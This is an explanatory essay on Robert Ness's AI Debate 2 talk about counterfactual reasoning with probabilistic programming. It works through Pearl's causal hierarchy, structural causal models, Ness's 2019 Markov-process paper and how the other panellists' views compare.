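# Robert Osazuwa Ness at AI Debate 2 (December 2020): Causal Reasoning Through Probabilistic Programming

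## The event, the speaker and the ideas behind the talk

In a short talk on 23 December 2020, Robert Osazuwa Ness, a statistician and machine-learning engineer, argued that probabilistic programming would be key to building machines that reason about cause and effect. Probabilistic programming is a way of writing statistical models as computer code. Ness mainly had in mind causal reasoning about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

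Ness spoke at AI Debate 2, an online event whose full title was "Moving AI Forward: An Interdisciplinary Approach". Vincent Boucher, president of Montreal.AI, arranged it with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, who moderated.

### The two debates

The first debate had taken place exactly a year earlier, on 23 December 2019, at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Montreal.AI's page for the event, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists the theme as "The Best Way Forward For AI". Marcus faced Yoshua Bengio, a leading proponent of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Synced reported that Marcus later described the question between them as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach artificial general intelligence. According to one viewer's summary in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, Bengio thought deep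 learning could get there by its own means, while Marcus wanted a hybrid that also manipulates symbols and borrows from other disciplines. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) described the two as sharing common ground on hybrid systems and differing over terminology and the history of the methods.

The 2020 event replaced the one-on-one debate with panels. The organisers' page, *AI Debate 2* (2020), lists sixteen speakers on three panels: "Architecture and Challenges", "Insights from Neuroscience and Psychology" and "Towards AI we Can Trust". Each speaker had about three minutes, followed by discussion. Because of this format, the viewer quoted above thought it more a showcase of ideas than a debate. Ness sat on the architecture panel with Yejin Choi, who works on language and common sense; Luis Lamb, who combines neural networks with logic; Fei-Fei Li, a specialist in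 computer vision; Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causation underlies Ness's work; Kenneth Stanley, who studies evolution and open-ended invention; and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Li spoke first, followed by Pearl and then Ness.

Few sources cover the talk. The organisers' page gives its title, "Causal Reasoning with (Deep) Probabilistic Programming", and a link to the video. Boucher's list of recommended reading, *AI Debate 2* (2020), includes one paper for Ness, which he co-wrote in 2019, on counterfactuals in complex systems. Tiernan Ray's report for ZDNet is the only press account that describes what he said, and it does so in two short paragraphs. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Debate 2* reposts part of that report. Synced's report and VentureBeat's *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021* do not mention him.

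Ray's account also needs to be read with care. Ray quotes Pearl as saying "We are sitting on a goldmine" and explains that he meant deep learning. But in *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning* (2020), an edited script of the talk that Pearl posted five days later, the gold mine is clearly the machinery of causal inference. Ray could have misread Ness, the next speaker, too, so the few words he quotes from Ness are more trustworthy than his paraphrase.

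### Ness in 2020

Ness came to causation through cell biology. His doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Bayesian causal inference of cell signal transduction from proteomics experiments* (2016), is about the chains of proteins that carry a signal through a cell. Measurements show which proteins rise and fall together but not always which one drives the other, and part of the thesis is a method for choosing experiments that would show the direction. In an interview recorded in 2023 for the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Causal Models, Biology, Generative AI & RL* (2024), he recalled that an algorithm could easily turn such data into a causal diagram, but asked, "And then what?" Laboratory biologists wanted to find a new drug target or decide what to measure next. They also already knew some facts, such as that two particular proteins never interact, and he turned to Bayesian methods partly because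 they let him include that knowledge in the model.

Ness probably spoke as an independent engineer and teacher, though the date he left the start-up Gamalon is uncertain. In January 2020, TWIML's *Causality 101 with Robert Ness* (2020) introduced him as a research engineer at Gamalon and an instructor at Northeastern University. Futurium's *Moving AI Forward* (2020), which announced the December event, calls him a "Machine learning research engineer" and names no employer, while Boucher's reading list gives his homepage as altdeep.ai. In January 2021, *Leveraging Structured Biological Knowledge for Counterfactual Inference*, a paper on viral disease by Zucker, Paneri and colleagues (2021), listed him as an author at "Altdeep, Boston". He is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research.

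The talk's thesis was at least four years old. In a 2016 blog post, *The rise of probabilistic programming and causal inference*, Ness advised newcomers to data science to look past deep learning, which was already in fashion, and bet that causal inference would be the next big thing. He expected the growing popularity of probabilistic programming to drive it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions about the world into three levels. He presented it just before Ness spoke, and proposed that a system able to handle all three levels should be credited with "deep understanding". The example of Anna, a patient who took a drug and recovered, can show how the levels differ.

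The lowest level is seeing, which covers questions such as how many of the patients who took the drug recovered. The notation is P(recovery | drug), the probability of recovery given that one observes the drug being taken.

The next kind of question is about doing, or intervention. For example, how many patients would recover if a doctor gave them the drug regardless of who they were? Intervening means setting a variable to a value from outside, rather than observing that it has that value. Pearl writes the drug question with the do operator, as P(recovery | do(drug)).

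The top level is imagining, which involves counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. For example, if Anna took the drug and got better, we can ask whether she would have got better without it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes the probability of a counterfactual as P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′). This is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′.

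Why can't a large enough pile of records answer all three? Take some invented figures for 200 patients.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| Severe illness | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 recovered (58%) | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) |

Patients on the drug recovered less often than the others, 58% against 70%. But suppose doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were already severely ill. Then the bottom row compares a sick group with a healthier one. Pearl's remedy, for a third variable that influences both treatment and outcome, is to take the recovery rate within each severity group and weight it by that group's share of all patients:

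P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same sum for patients without the drug gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. On this reading, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points.

Now suppose the hospital recorded severity a week after treatment began, the drug itself made mild illnesses severe, and nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. The table would be identical. But severity would now be one of the drug's effects, so correcting for it would hide the harm. The raw comparison would be the right one: the drug lowers recovery from 70% to 58%. Both accounts fit the same data but lead to opposite decisions about whether to prescribe the drug. Even a million more records of the same kind would not show which account is true. We would need to know when severity was recorded, which the table doesn't include.

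The example is an instance of a general result called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains it, for any causal model one can find a second model that gives the same answers to questions about observations but different answers to questions about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes a closely related result as the formal version of the familiar warning that, without assumptions, correlation never implies causation.

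A randomised trial directly measures the effect of giving the drug, because chance decides who gets it and severity has no influence. Suppose a trial confirms the first reading, with 70% of patients recovering on the drug and 55% without it. Anna was in the treated group and recovered. Did the drug cause her recovery?

The two totals are consistent with different chances that Anna needed the drug. The drug may never harm anyone: 55% of patients would recover either way, 15% recover only with the drug, and 30% stay ill regardless. Anna is then one of the 70% who recover on the drug, and the chance that she needed it is 15 in 70, about 21%. Or the drug may help many and hurt many, so that 45% recover only with it, 30% recover only without it, and 25% recover either way. The trial would produce the same totals, but Anna's chance of having needed the drug would be 45 in 70, about 64%. Telling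 these cases apart would require seeing the same patients both with and without treatment, and as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run the experiment on people who have already had the drug. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. PyCon DE's *Causal Inference through the lens of probabilistic programming* explains that a single individual only ever shows one of the possible outcomes.

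Machine learning has mostly stayed on the lower levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) includes a version of the hierarchy that lists typical methods by level. It matches seeing with ordinary learning from data, and doing with multi-armed bandits, which are programs that learn by repeatedly choosing among options and observing the reward. It lists no method for imagining.

### Structural causal models

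What the records and the trial lack, a structural causal model supplies by assumption. It is a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term, the noise standing for everything the model leaves out. For Anna's hospital, on the reading in which doctors treat the sickest first, three equations are enough:

- Severity = noise₁
- Drug = f(Severity, noise₂)
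- Recovery = g(Severity, Drug, noise₃)

The equations work in only one direction. Severity helps determine who gets the drug, but changing the prescription does not change the severity already recorded. An intervention replaces the second equation with "Drug = yes" and leaves the others unchanged. Zucker and colleagues describe the same operation on a diagram, where it removes every arrow pointing into the variable that the experimenter has fixed.

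A counterfactual also depends on the noise terms. Zucker and colleagues define the outcome an individual would have had under another treatment as the value the altered equations give when her own noise terms are unchanged. To find Anna's outcome without the drug, we therefore keep her constitution and luck the same.

Suppose noise₃ is a number between 0 and 1, different for each patient, and a patient recovers if her number falls below a threshold. For mild cases the threshold is 0.9 with the drug and 0.8 without it, and for severe cases it is 0.5 with the drug and 0.3 without it. These thresholds reproduce the recovery rates in the table and imply that the drug never hurts anyone, because it raises the threshold for mild and severe patients alike. Of the 58 treated patients in the table who recovered, the model implies that 18 (2 mild cases and 16 severe ones), or 31%, would not have recovered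 without the drug. In the randomised trial, where only half of the treated patients are severely ill, the same equations give 21%. These percentages depend on the form the modeller chose for g, and another equation could match every recovery rate in the table but give different percentages.

A structural causal model always produces an answer, but that answer is only as reliable as its equations. Zucker and colleagues, including Ness, concede that specifying such models takes substantial domain expertise and does not scale easily to large systems.

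### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is computer code that makes random choices and can be used to infer which choices probably led to an observed result. *Doubly Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes two instructions that set it apart from ordinary code. One, usually called "sample", draws a value at random, and the other, "observe", ties a variable to real-world data.

The hospital model can be translated into a program almost line by line. The program tosses a fair coin to set the severity of the illness, then prescribes the drug with probability 0.8 if the illness is severe and 0.2 if it is mild. It then draws a number between 0 and 1, compares it with the threshold, and records whether the patient recovers. Each forward run simulates one patient, and many thousands of runs reproduce the proportions in the table.

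Running the program backwards means fixing a result and inferring the choices that led to it. Anna took the drug, so the chance that she was severely ill is 80%. Adding the fact that she recovered lowers the chance to 40 in 58, or 69%, because mild cases recover more often. The crudest way to get this number is to run the simulator many times, discard every run that does not match Anna, and calculate the share of severe cases among the rest. Practical systems use faster methods and apply them automatically to whatever model the user has written. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) compare this automation to the software that computes gradients for neural networks. They credit that software with much of deep learning's rapid progress and hope for a similar effect on probabilistic models. The word "deep" in Ness's title refers to deep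 probabilistic programming, in which some parts of the program are neural networks learned from data.

Inferring Anna's severity is still only seeing. The user moves up the hierarchy by editing the program, for instance by replacing the prescription line with "Drug = yes", but this works only if each line stands for a real mechanism. Ness's 2016 post is based on the observation that people already tend to write such models that way. They draw a diagram of arrows and sample from the causes down to the effects, often without noticing that they are reasoning causally. But a programmer could also sample the drug first and the severity second, with the probabilities adjusted to match. The simulated records would be the same, but the edited program would predict the drug's effect incorrectly. The programming language cannot distinguish the two versions, so the person who writes the model has to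 know which way the arrows run.

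## What Ness argued, and how a program answers a counterfactual question

Ray mostly paraphrases Ness in the part of his report that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted. Ness describes himself there as an engineer interested in building things and says that "Probabilistic programming will be key" to solving causal reasoning. According to Ray, Ness said that probabilistic programming could produce agents that reason counterfactually, a subject he called "near and dear to my heart", and that this could answer the "If only?" question that Pearl had just placed at the top of his hierarchy.

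Ray mentions no example, software or application from the talk. He also reports nothing from Ness about common sense, although the topic came up on the same panel. VentureBeat attributes the remarks on common sense to Pearl and Choi.

Ness had complained earlier, in *The rise of probabilistic programming and causal inference*, that engineers usually start from a menu of algorithms, pick one they already know, and bend the problem to fit it. With probabilistic programming, a biologist or a linguist could instead describe how their own subject works. Ness expected this to bring interventions and counterfactuals to people outside statistics. But according to the abstract of a later talk he gave for PyMC Labs, a consultancy named after a probabilistic programming library, probabilistic programming and causal inference have grown into separate communities with little contact, even though both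 model the process that generates the data.

For the argument in detail, the best source is the one paper that Boucher's reading list gives for Ness.

### From a simulator to a counterfactual

*Integrating Markov processes with structural causal modeling enables counterfactual inference* (Ness, Paneri and Vitek, 2019) starts from Markov process models, which biologists already use. These models describe a system as a series of chance events whose rates depend only on the system's current state. In a cell, the events might be one protein switching another on or off. To predict the result of an intervention, a biologist changes a rate, runs the simulation many times, each time until the counts settle, and averages the results. But a Markov process model has no explicit noise term to carry over from one run to an altered version of that run, so it can't be used to answer a counterfactual question.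 A structural causal model has such a term, but someone must supply the model's equations. Ness and his co-authors derived them from the Markov process model.

Once the equations exist, the procedure has four steps:

1. Observe the system, and fix the program's variables at the measured values.
2. Run the program backwards to infer which noise values could have produced those measurements.
3. In a copy of the program, replace the equation for one variable with the value of interest.
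4. Run the edited copy forwards with the noise from step 2, instead of drawing new noise.

The paper's small example has three molecules, X₁, X₂ and Y, with 100 particles of each. Every particle is either active or inactive. Active X₁ particles activate Y, and active X₂ particles deactivate it. A measurement shows 34 active particles of X₁, 45 of X₂ and 56 of Y. The counterfactual question is how many Y particles would have been active if X₁ had had 50 active particles.

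Y particles switch on at the rate v₁ × X₁ × (100 − Y) and off at the rate v₂ × X₂ × Y. The system settles where the two rates balance, and the chance θ that any given Y particle is on is then

θ = v₁X₁ / (v₁X₁ + v₂X₂)

The number of active Y particles follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Ness and colleagues leave v₁ and v₂ as symbols, so suppose for illustration that both equal 1. Then θ is 34/79, or about 0.43, and the model gives an average of about 43 with a standard deviation of about 5. The measured count of 56 is about 2.6 standard deviations above that average.

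The next task is to write Y as an equation with a noise term. Ness and colleagues draw a number N between 0 and 1 and treat it as a rank:

Y = F⁻¹(N; 100, θ)

F⁻¹ is the inverse of the binomial cumulative distribution function. If N is 0.5, Y is the median count. If N is 0.99, Y is a count that only about one run in a hundred exceeds. For Y to be 56 when the average is 43, N must have been about 0.995.

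Setting X₁ to 50 leaves X₂ at 45, because X₁ has no influence on it, and raises θ to 50/95, or 0.53. A fresh run with new noise would give about 53 on average. But in the counterfactual N is still about 0.995, and at that rank the count is 65 or 66. Comparing the fresh prediction of 53 with the measured 56 would wrongly suggest that adding an activator lowers Y. With the noise held fixed, the extra X₁ adds 9 or 10 active particles.

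Keeping the noise can also compensate for a mistake in the model. Suppose 56 was a typical result because v₁ is really 1.7, not 1 as the modeller believes. The true average is about 56 when X₁ is 34 and about 65 when X₁ is 50. With X₁ at 50, the wrong model still gives 53 when run with fresh noise. The counterfactual gives 65 or 66, because the inferred noise offsets the error in the rate. This works only when the error has a similar effect before and after the intervention.

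Ness and colleagues wrote their program in Pyro, a probabilistic programming language that runs on the deep-learning library PyTorch. General-purpose commands handle most of the four steps. In the follow-up paper by Zucker and colleagues, the command "pyro.do" carries out the intervention, and Pyro's standard inference routines recover the noise. In 2019, Pyro's faster inference method produced errors when the user fixed the output of an exact equation, so Ness and colleagues had to make their equations slightly inexact.

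*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) takes a stronger position than the one Ray attributes to Ness. It argues that ordinary probabilistic modelling can answer any interventional or counterfactual question without special causal tools or notation, though it grants that these are useful. On this view, the "do" command would be convenient but not necessary, and the modeller would still have to write down what stays the same between the actual case and the imagined one.

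### Tests on simulated cells

Ness and colleagues tried the method on two signalling systems. The smaller is the MAPK pathway, a chain of three proteins that helps determine a cell's fate. An input signal activates MAP3K, which activates MAP2K, which activates MAPK. The simulation began with one particle of the input and 100 inactive molecules of each protein, and ran for 100 seconds, by which time the counts had settled. They then asked how much active MAPK there would have been if MAP3K had been at the lower level produced by cutting its activation rate to a third.

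Nobody could check the answer in a real cell, but a simulation can be rerun with the same random seed, a number that fixes every random draw. For each of 500 seeds, the authors ran the simulation twice, once with the normal rate and once with the reduced one. They then compared the differences between paired runs with the effects that the structural causal model predicted. With each of three sets of rates, the model's predictions centred on the true effect. The predictions varied less than the simulated differences, probably because the model sets MAP3K to an exact value, while a change of rate lets it fluctuate.

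They also tested a deliberately wrong model. They generated the "observed" data with the correct simulator, but made their predictions with a model in which they had altered the rate at which MAP2K becomes active. Over 50 repetitions, direct simulation from the wrong model missed the true effect by 1.03 molecules on average, while the counterfactual method, which used the same model plus the observation, missed by 0.343.

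The larger system, which responds to insulin-like growth factor, is harder because its proteins influence each other by more than one route. The protein Ras raises the activity of the protein Erk through one chain of reactions and lowers it through another. The authors asked what would have happened to Erk if the activation rate of Ras had been a sixth of its original value, and used 300 seeds. With one wrong rate in the model, the average error was 92.55 for direct simulation and 7.563 for the counterfactual method.

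An error of 92 is very large for a protein with 100 molecules in the model, and much of this gap reflects how badly a single wrong rate can distort the simulator's output. The comparison also slightly favors the counterfactual method, which used the observed data while the direct simulation did not. A biologist with the same data might have re-estimated the faulty rate, an alternative the paper does not test.

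Zucker and colleagues later applied the same steps to COVID-19. They imagined two severely ill patients who had received tocilizumab, a drug that suppresses part of the immune response, and asked how severe each patient's cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction, would have been without it. The two were equally ill on the drug, but the model predicted that without it, the patient with less virus and a higher dose would have fared worse, presumably because the drug had been suppressing more of that patient's reaction. An average effect for all patients would not have shown this difference. Both patients were simulated using a model the team had written, because the team had found no suitable public data on real patients. The test therefore showed that the method could recover a known set of equations, but not whether those equations describe the disease. The team lists feedback loops and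 unmeasured common causes among the threats to its conclusions.

### One set of data, several counterfactuals

The answer of 65 or 66 depends on treating the noise as a rank that stays the same when X₁ changes, which the data don't require. The table compares this rule with three invented alternatives. All four rules reproduce the same distribution of Y at every setting of X₁ and X₂, so no observation or experiment of the kind described above could distinguish them.

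| How the noise determines Y | Y if X₁ had been 50 | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|
| The run keeps its rank (Ness and colleagues) | 65 or 66 | Yes |
| Each of the 100 particles has its own threshold for being on | About 63 on average | Yes |
| Every setting of X₁ has its own, unrelated luck | About 53 on average | No |
| The rank turns upside down once X₁ passes 40 | 39 or 40 | No |

This is the identification problem. A causal question is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together fix one answer to it. Here the data alone leave the field open, and Ness and colleagues narrow it by assuming monotonicity. If raising X₁ increases Y on average, then raising X₁ must never reduce Y for any value of the noise. In symbols, for any two settings a and b:

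if E[Y | do(X₁ = a)] ≥ E[Y | do(X₁ = b)], then f(a, n) ≥ f(b, n) for every n

The upside-down rule fails this test. It takes a run with 56 active particles and reduces it to about 40 by adding an activator.

In Anna's case, assuming monotonicity narrows the chance that she needed the drug from between 21% and 64% to exactly 21%. Ness and colleagues mention that their assumption identifies this quantity, the "probability of necessity". The assumption is easy to accept for a molecule whose only effect in the model is to switch on another, but it is a strong claim about every patient when a drug has side effects.

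Even then, monotonicity does not determine a single answer, since two rules in the table satisfy it and give 63 and about 65. The difference is small here, but it takes the rank equation to settle which answer is used. Ness and colleagues also defend their equations on the grounds that they take their rates from the simulator and agree with its paired runs, which ties the answer to known chemistry. But giving two runs the same seed is also a choice about which luck carries over from one to the other.

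Three reviewers assessed the paper for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that published it. One did not see why identification counted as a benefit of the method when it came from the monotonicity assumption, and found the binomial distribution restrictive. The authors' reply satisfied this reviewer, who raised the score to 6. Another wanted proofs that a conversion exists for every Markov process model and that it always works. The third was enthusiastic but noted that two case studies amount to a proof of concept.

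In their response, which NeurIPS also published, the authors said that any probability model has a class of structural causal models that match it, and that monotonicity selects one of them. They promised a lemma stating that if the settled distribution has an exact formula, a class of matching causal models exists, and its members agree with the simulator on both observations and interventions. The main text of the published paper contains no such lemma. The summary review from NeurIPS asked the authors to work on the missing proofs and make the presentation much more readable. The lemma would have shown that a conversion exists, but not that the selected model is the true one, since every model in the class fits equally well.

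Researchers have since tried reporting a range instead of choosing one model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, did so for systems in which an agent acts step by step and the results depend partly on chance. In one of their small examples, a system starts in state 0 and moves to state 1, though it could have moved to state 2. The ordinary chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.6. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual chance that the system would have reached state 2 if it had started in state 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. A popular ready-made causal model, the Gumbel-max model, gives a single value of 0.65.

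Lally and colleagues object that the system could have reached state 2 the first time but did not, which is hardly a reason to think state 2 more likely the second time. They turn this objection into a rule that they also call monotonicity, though it differs from the one Ness used. Combined with another assumption, about when a changed starting point may change the outcome, the rule narrows the range to 0.6. A range of 0 to 1 is correct but useless for choosing an action, and here too assumptions narrowed it.

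### What "deep" adds

In his course notes, *Introduction and overview*, Ness promises to teach both counterfactual reasoning and the engineering of deep probabilistic models in Pyro. The cell models did not need neural networks, because a chemist can write out the equations for them by hand. A neural network is useful when nobody can write out the equation, such as the one that turns a person's age into a brain scan.

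Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker built such models in Pyro in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020). People still draw the arrows between causes and effects, while neural networks learn the equations from data. The hard part is inferring the noise, because an image has thousands of pixels and most neural networks cannot be run backwards. For simple quantities such as age, Pawlowski and colleagues used networks that they could reverse exactly. For images, they trained a second network to estimate the noise.

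They first tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which they had altered so that thicker strokes made a digit brighter. Because they had written this rule, they knew what each digit would have looked like with thicker strokes. A model with the correct arrows had an average error of 17.6 per pixel. Without the arrow from thickness to brightness, the error was 31.8, because the model thickened the digit but didn't change its brightness. A model in which neither property influenced the image returned the original picture, with an error of 41.6. All three models used neural networks, so the differences in error came from the arrows.

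The authors then trained a model on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and asked what a person's brain would look like at another age. At older ages, the model enlarged the fluid-filled cavities and shrank the whole brain, but kept the person's individual pattern of folds. These changes are plausible, but the authors had no true answer to compare them with. They suggest using a second scan of the same person, taken years later, as an approximate check.

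The networks also make the identification problem worse. A flexible network can fit the same scans with many different equations, and Pawlowski and colleagues warn that counterfactual questions may then have no unique answer. Their method also requires data on every common cause of the variables in the model. Anna's hospital would have to record the severity of every patient's illness before anyone prescribed the drug.

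## Where the other panellists agreed and differed

Synced reported that Marcus closed the event by saying he saw a lot of convergence among the panellists. Pearl, Choi and Lamb all wanted to add something to deep learning, though not the same thing. In the written accounts, Ness responds only to Pearl, so any comparison of his views with those of Choi, Lamb, Kahneman and Sutton is an inference from what each of them said and wrote.

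### Knowledge from outside the data

Pearl admitted in the script of his talk that his definition of "deep understanding" might look like cheating, since he had taken the abilities of a causal model and made them the standard for everything else. He defended it by arguing that causal reasoning runs through everyday language, science, humour and people's sense of justice, which makes causal models a good place to test theories of other mental abilities. This is a reason to think understanding requires causal reasoning, but not that causal reasoning is enough. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), Pearl had called a grasp of cause and effect necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

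He wanted a hybrid system that combines data with expert knowledge, common sense, concepts passed on by culture, and the innate "causal templates" that he thinks help toddlers understand their toys. According to VentureBeat, he added that even if a machine somehow learned this structure from data, it would still need to represent it in a form people can understand. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) also gives a practical reason for not relying on data alone. Evolution could learn slowly from raw experience, but during the COVID-19 outbreak people had to act quickly on sparse and unreliable data, and they relied mainly on existing models of how epidemics spread.

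Ness's method fits this plan well. The biologist's reactions and rates come from outside the data, other people can read the program, and the definition of a counterfactual is Pearl's. Ness adds software that does the calculation.

The two approaches differ when the data and the assumptions are not enough to answer a question. Pearl describes an "inference engine" that takes a causal diagram, a question and some data. It first looks for a formula that would answer the question from data of that kind, and it should report failure if none exists. A causal diagram shows only which variables influence which. A probabilistic program contains complete equations, so it returns a number for any question about its variables. Given the results of the drug trial and asked for the chance that Anna needed the drug, Pearl's engine would report failure. A program would return a number from 21% to 64%, depending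 on the equation its author chose.

Pearl notes that a civil court holds a defendant responsible if, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action. If Anna had been injured instead of recovering, the difference between 21% and 64% would therefore change the verdict. A careful programmer can check for identification before running the program, but the program will run even if the check is skipped or fails.

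### Common sense

Choi told the panel that "common sense is one of the fundamental missing pieces" and that researchers now know how to solve a dataset with deep learning "without solving the underlying task". In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) illustrates the gap with the psychologist Roger Shepard's drawing of two monsters in a tunnel. A computer vision system can label the monsters and the tunnel, but a person immediately sees a chase, with a hostile pursuer and a frightened victim, although the two faces are identical. The person doesn't first rule out the idea that the monsters are running backwards, and would readily drop the story on learning that they were practising a dance.

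Choi concludes that people generate such inferences on the fly instead of scoring a fixed list of options, since no list could hold all the possibilities. She therefore thinks natural language is a better medium for common sense than formal logic, which needs someone to supply all the variables and rules in advance. She also says that adding probabilities to the logic would let a system revise its conclusions, but would not add any concept that the author had left out.

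Though Choi was writing about logic, her objection also applies to Ness's programs. Anna's program can't be used to work out whether she would have recovered if her daughter had not driven her to hospital a day early, because none of its three variables represents her daughter. Probabilistic programs are more flexible than a fixed list of variables, since the code can create new patients or proteins as it runs. But a programmer still has to describe each kind of thing and how it behaves. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez and Lamb (2020) distinguish expert knowledge, which aims to be precise, from common sense, which is approximate and hard to specify. Ness's cell models are built from expert knowledge and do not solve Choi's problem.

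Choi's own approach to counterfactuals works directly on language. In one example from her keynote slides, *Commonsense AI* (2021), Zeke's friends are dressing up for a Halloween party, and Zeke decides to go as a skeleton. Given a *Game of Thrones* party instead, DeLorean, an algorithm that Choi and her colleagues built around the language model GPT-2, rewrites the ending so that Zeke goes as a Stark, a member of one of the show's families. It drafts an ending from the new premise, measures how far the draft has strayed from the original ending, adjusts it, and repeats.

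Both methods try to keep as much as possible of what really happened. Ness's program does this by keeping the noise, while DeLorean keeps the wording, which is a poor substitute for a mechanism. If a car crashes on an icy road and we change the ice to dry tarmac, the ending closest to the original still includes the crash, and only the language model's estimate of what is plausible can remove it. In 2020 those estimates were poor. On the related task of filling in the missing middle of a story, DeLorean scored 2.97 for coherence in a human evaluation, while people scored 7.83.

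Choi doubted that bigger models alone would fix this. She wrote in her slides that nobody reaches the moon "by making the tallest building in the world taller", and she told the panel that "GPT-4, -5, or -6 may not cut it". Part of her evidence was COMET, a language model her team had trained on 1.33 million short statements about everyday causes, effects and objects. Human judges accepted 84.5% of COMET's inferences and 73.0% of those from GPT-3, which was more than 400 times larger. This is good evidence that such training helps a small model, but weaker evidence about how far larger models could get without it.

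At the third debate, in 2022, David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, described a way to combine the two approaches. According to the ZDNet report quoted in New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022), his company used language models to propose hypotheses and causal models to reason about them. A language model could well suggest adding the daughter to Anna's program, but someone would still have to check the direction of the causal arrows.

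### Logic or probability

Lamb wanted to combine neural networks with logic. According to a machine-generated transcript published by HackerNoon, he called for systems whose results people can explain and prove correct, and cited his own proofs that neural networks can compute certain logics of time and possibility. Like Ness, he wanted the system to have an explicit part that people can inspect, but he would write it as logical rules rather than as equations with random noise, as Ness would.

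An example from De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, can show what the choice changes. The rule is that a mathematician is happy only with a coffee or a publication. Suppose a neural network looks at a photograph and is certain that the mathematician is happy, but gives coffee and publication a value of 0.5 each. If these values are independent probabilities, we list every combination of true and false, keep those that obey the rule, and add up their probabilities. The only combination that breaks the rule is a happy mathematician with neither, so

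P(rule holds) = 1 − (1 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. De Smet and De Raedt use a version that adds the two halves together, so the rule is completely satisfied and gets a value of 1. Here 0.5 means something like half having a coffee, whereas in the first calculation it means an even chance of having one.

Garcez and Lamb left open whether their field needs explicit probability, and if so, whether it belongs inside the network or among the symbols. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) argues that probability simplifies the link between logic and neural networks. Training needs a clear target and quantities that change smoothly. The probability of the training examples provides both, whereas a statement that is either true or false does not change smoothly. De Raedt went further in a talk abstract in *Integrating Reasoning Systems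 for Trustworthy AI* (2024), defining neurosymbolic AI as "Logic + Probability + Neural Networks". Deep probabilistic programming already has the last two. Still, several of the systems that De Smet and De Raedt catalogue use fuzzy logic instead, including one co-developed by Garcez, so probability seems convenient but not necessary.

Neither choice provides causal information. The coffee rule excludes one combination, but we can't infer from it whether taking the coffee away would make the mathematician unhappy. Garcez and Lamb argue that a neurosymbolic system should be able to handle all three of Pearl's levels, for instance by translating a trained network into logical rules. They extract the rules partly by querying the network, which they compare to Pearl's interventions.

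However, changing a network's input does not necessarily show what would happen if the same change were made in the world. For a mild patient, a network trained on the hospital table to predict recovery from severity and treatment would lower the predicted chance of recovery from 90% to 80% when the drug is switched from "yes" to "no". The prediction would be the same whether severity came before the treatment or resulted from it, though in the second case the drug does harm overall. Rules extracted from the network would have the same flaw, and Ness's program avoids it only if its author puts severity and treatment in the right order. Garcez and Lamb concede that progress on counterfactuals was recent and that much research remained.

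### Automatic counterfactuals

Lamb borrowed an analogy from Kahneman's psychology, comparing System 1 (automatic thought) to deep learning and System 2 (effortful thought) to symbol manipulation. Kahneman spoke on the second panel, and the organisers' page lists his talk as "System 1 is not non-symbolic". In the HackerNoon transcript, he objects that System 1 is too rich for the analogy because it includes language and a representation of the world that allows something like simulation.

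Kahneman then said that most events are neither expected nor surprising, and that people accept them as a normal continuation of what came before. When something abnormal happens, people are surprised without having to do anything. He concluded that much counterfactual thinking belongs to System 1, and that causality and common sense must too.

Kahneman had worked on the idea for decades. In *Norm Theory* (1986), he and Miller proposed that people judge how normal an event is against a standard they build on the spot, by recalling similar experiences or imagining alternatives to what happened.

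Ness's method, with its explicit steps, looks much more like System 2. It might therefore be the wrong kind of method if people do something similar without effort. One possible reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, whose ideas Sutton had used on the first panel. *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* summarises Marr's view that one can study an information-processing system by its goal, its procedure or its hardware. A program can correctly describe what a mind computes without describing how the mind does it. Explicit steps can also become fast and automatic, as when Pawlowski and colleagues trained a network to estimate the noise directly. Ness also wanted to build agents rather than model people.

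This reply depends on people and programs computing the same thing, which is doubtful. Recognising a surprise may take much less than working out a counterfactual. In Ness's cell example, we can tell from the average of 43 and the spread alone that 56 active particles is a surprising count, but we need a causal model to say how many there would have been with more of the activator. Kahneman's step from surprise to causality therefore needs more argument than the transcript contains.

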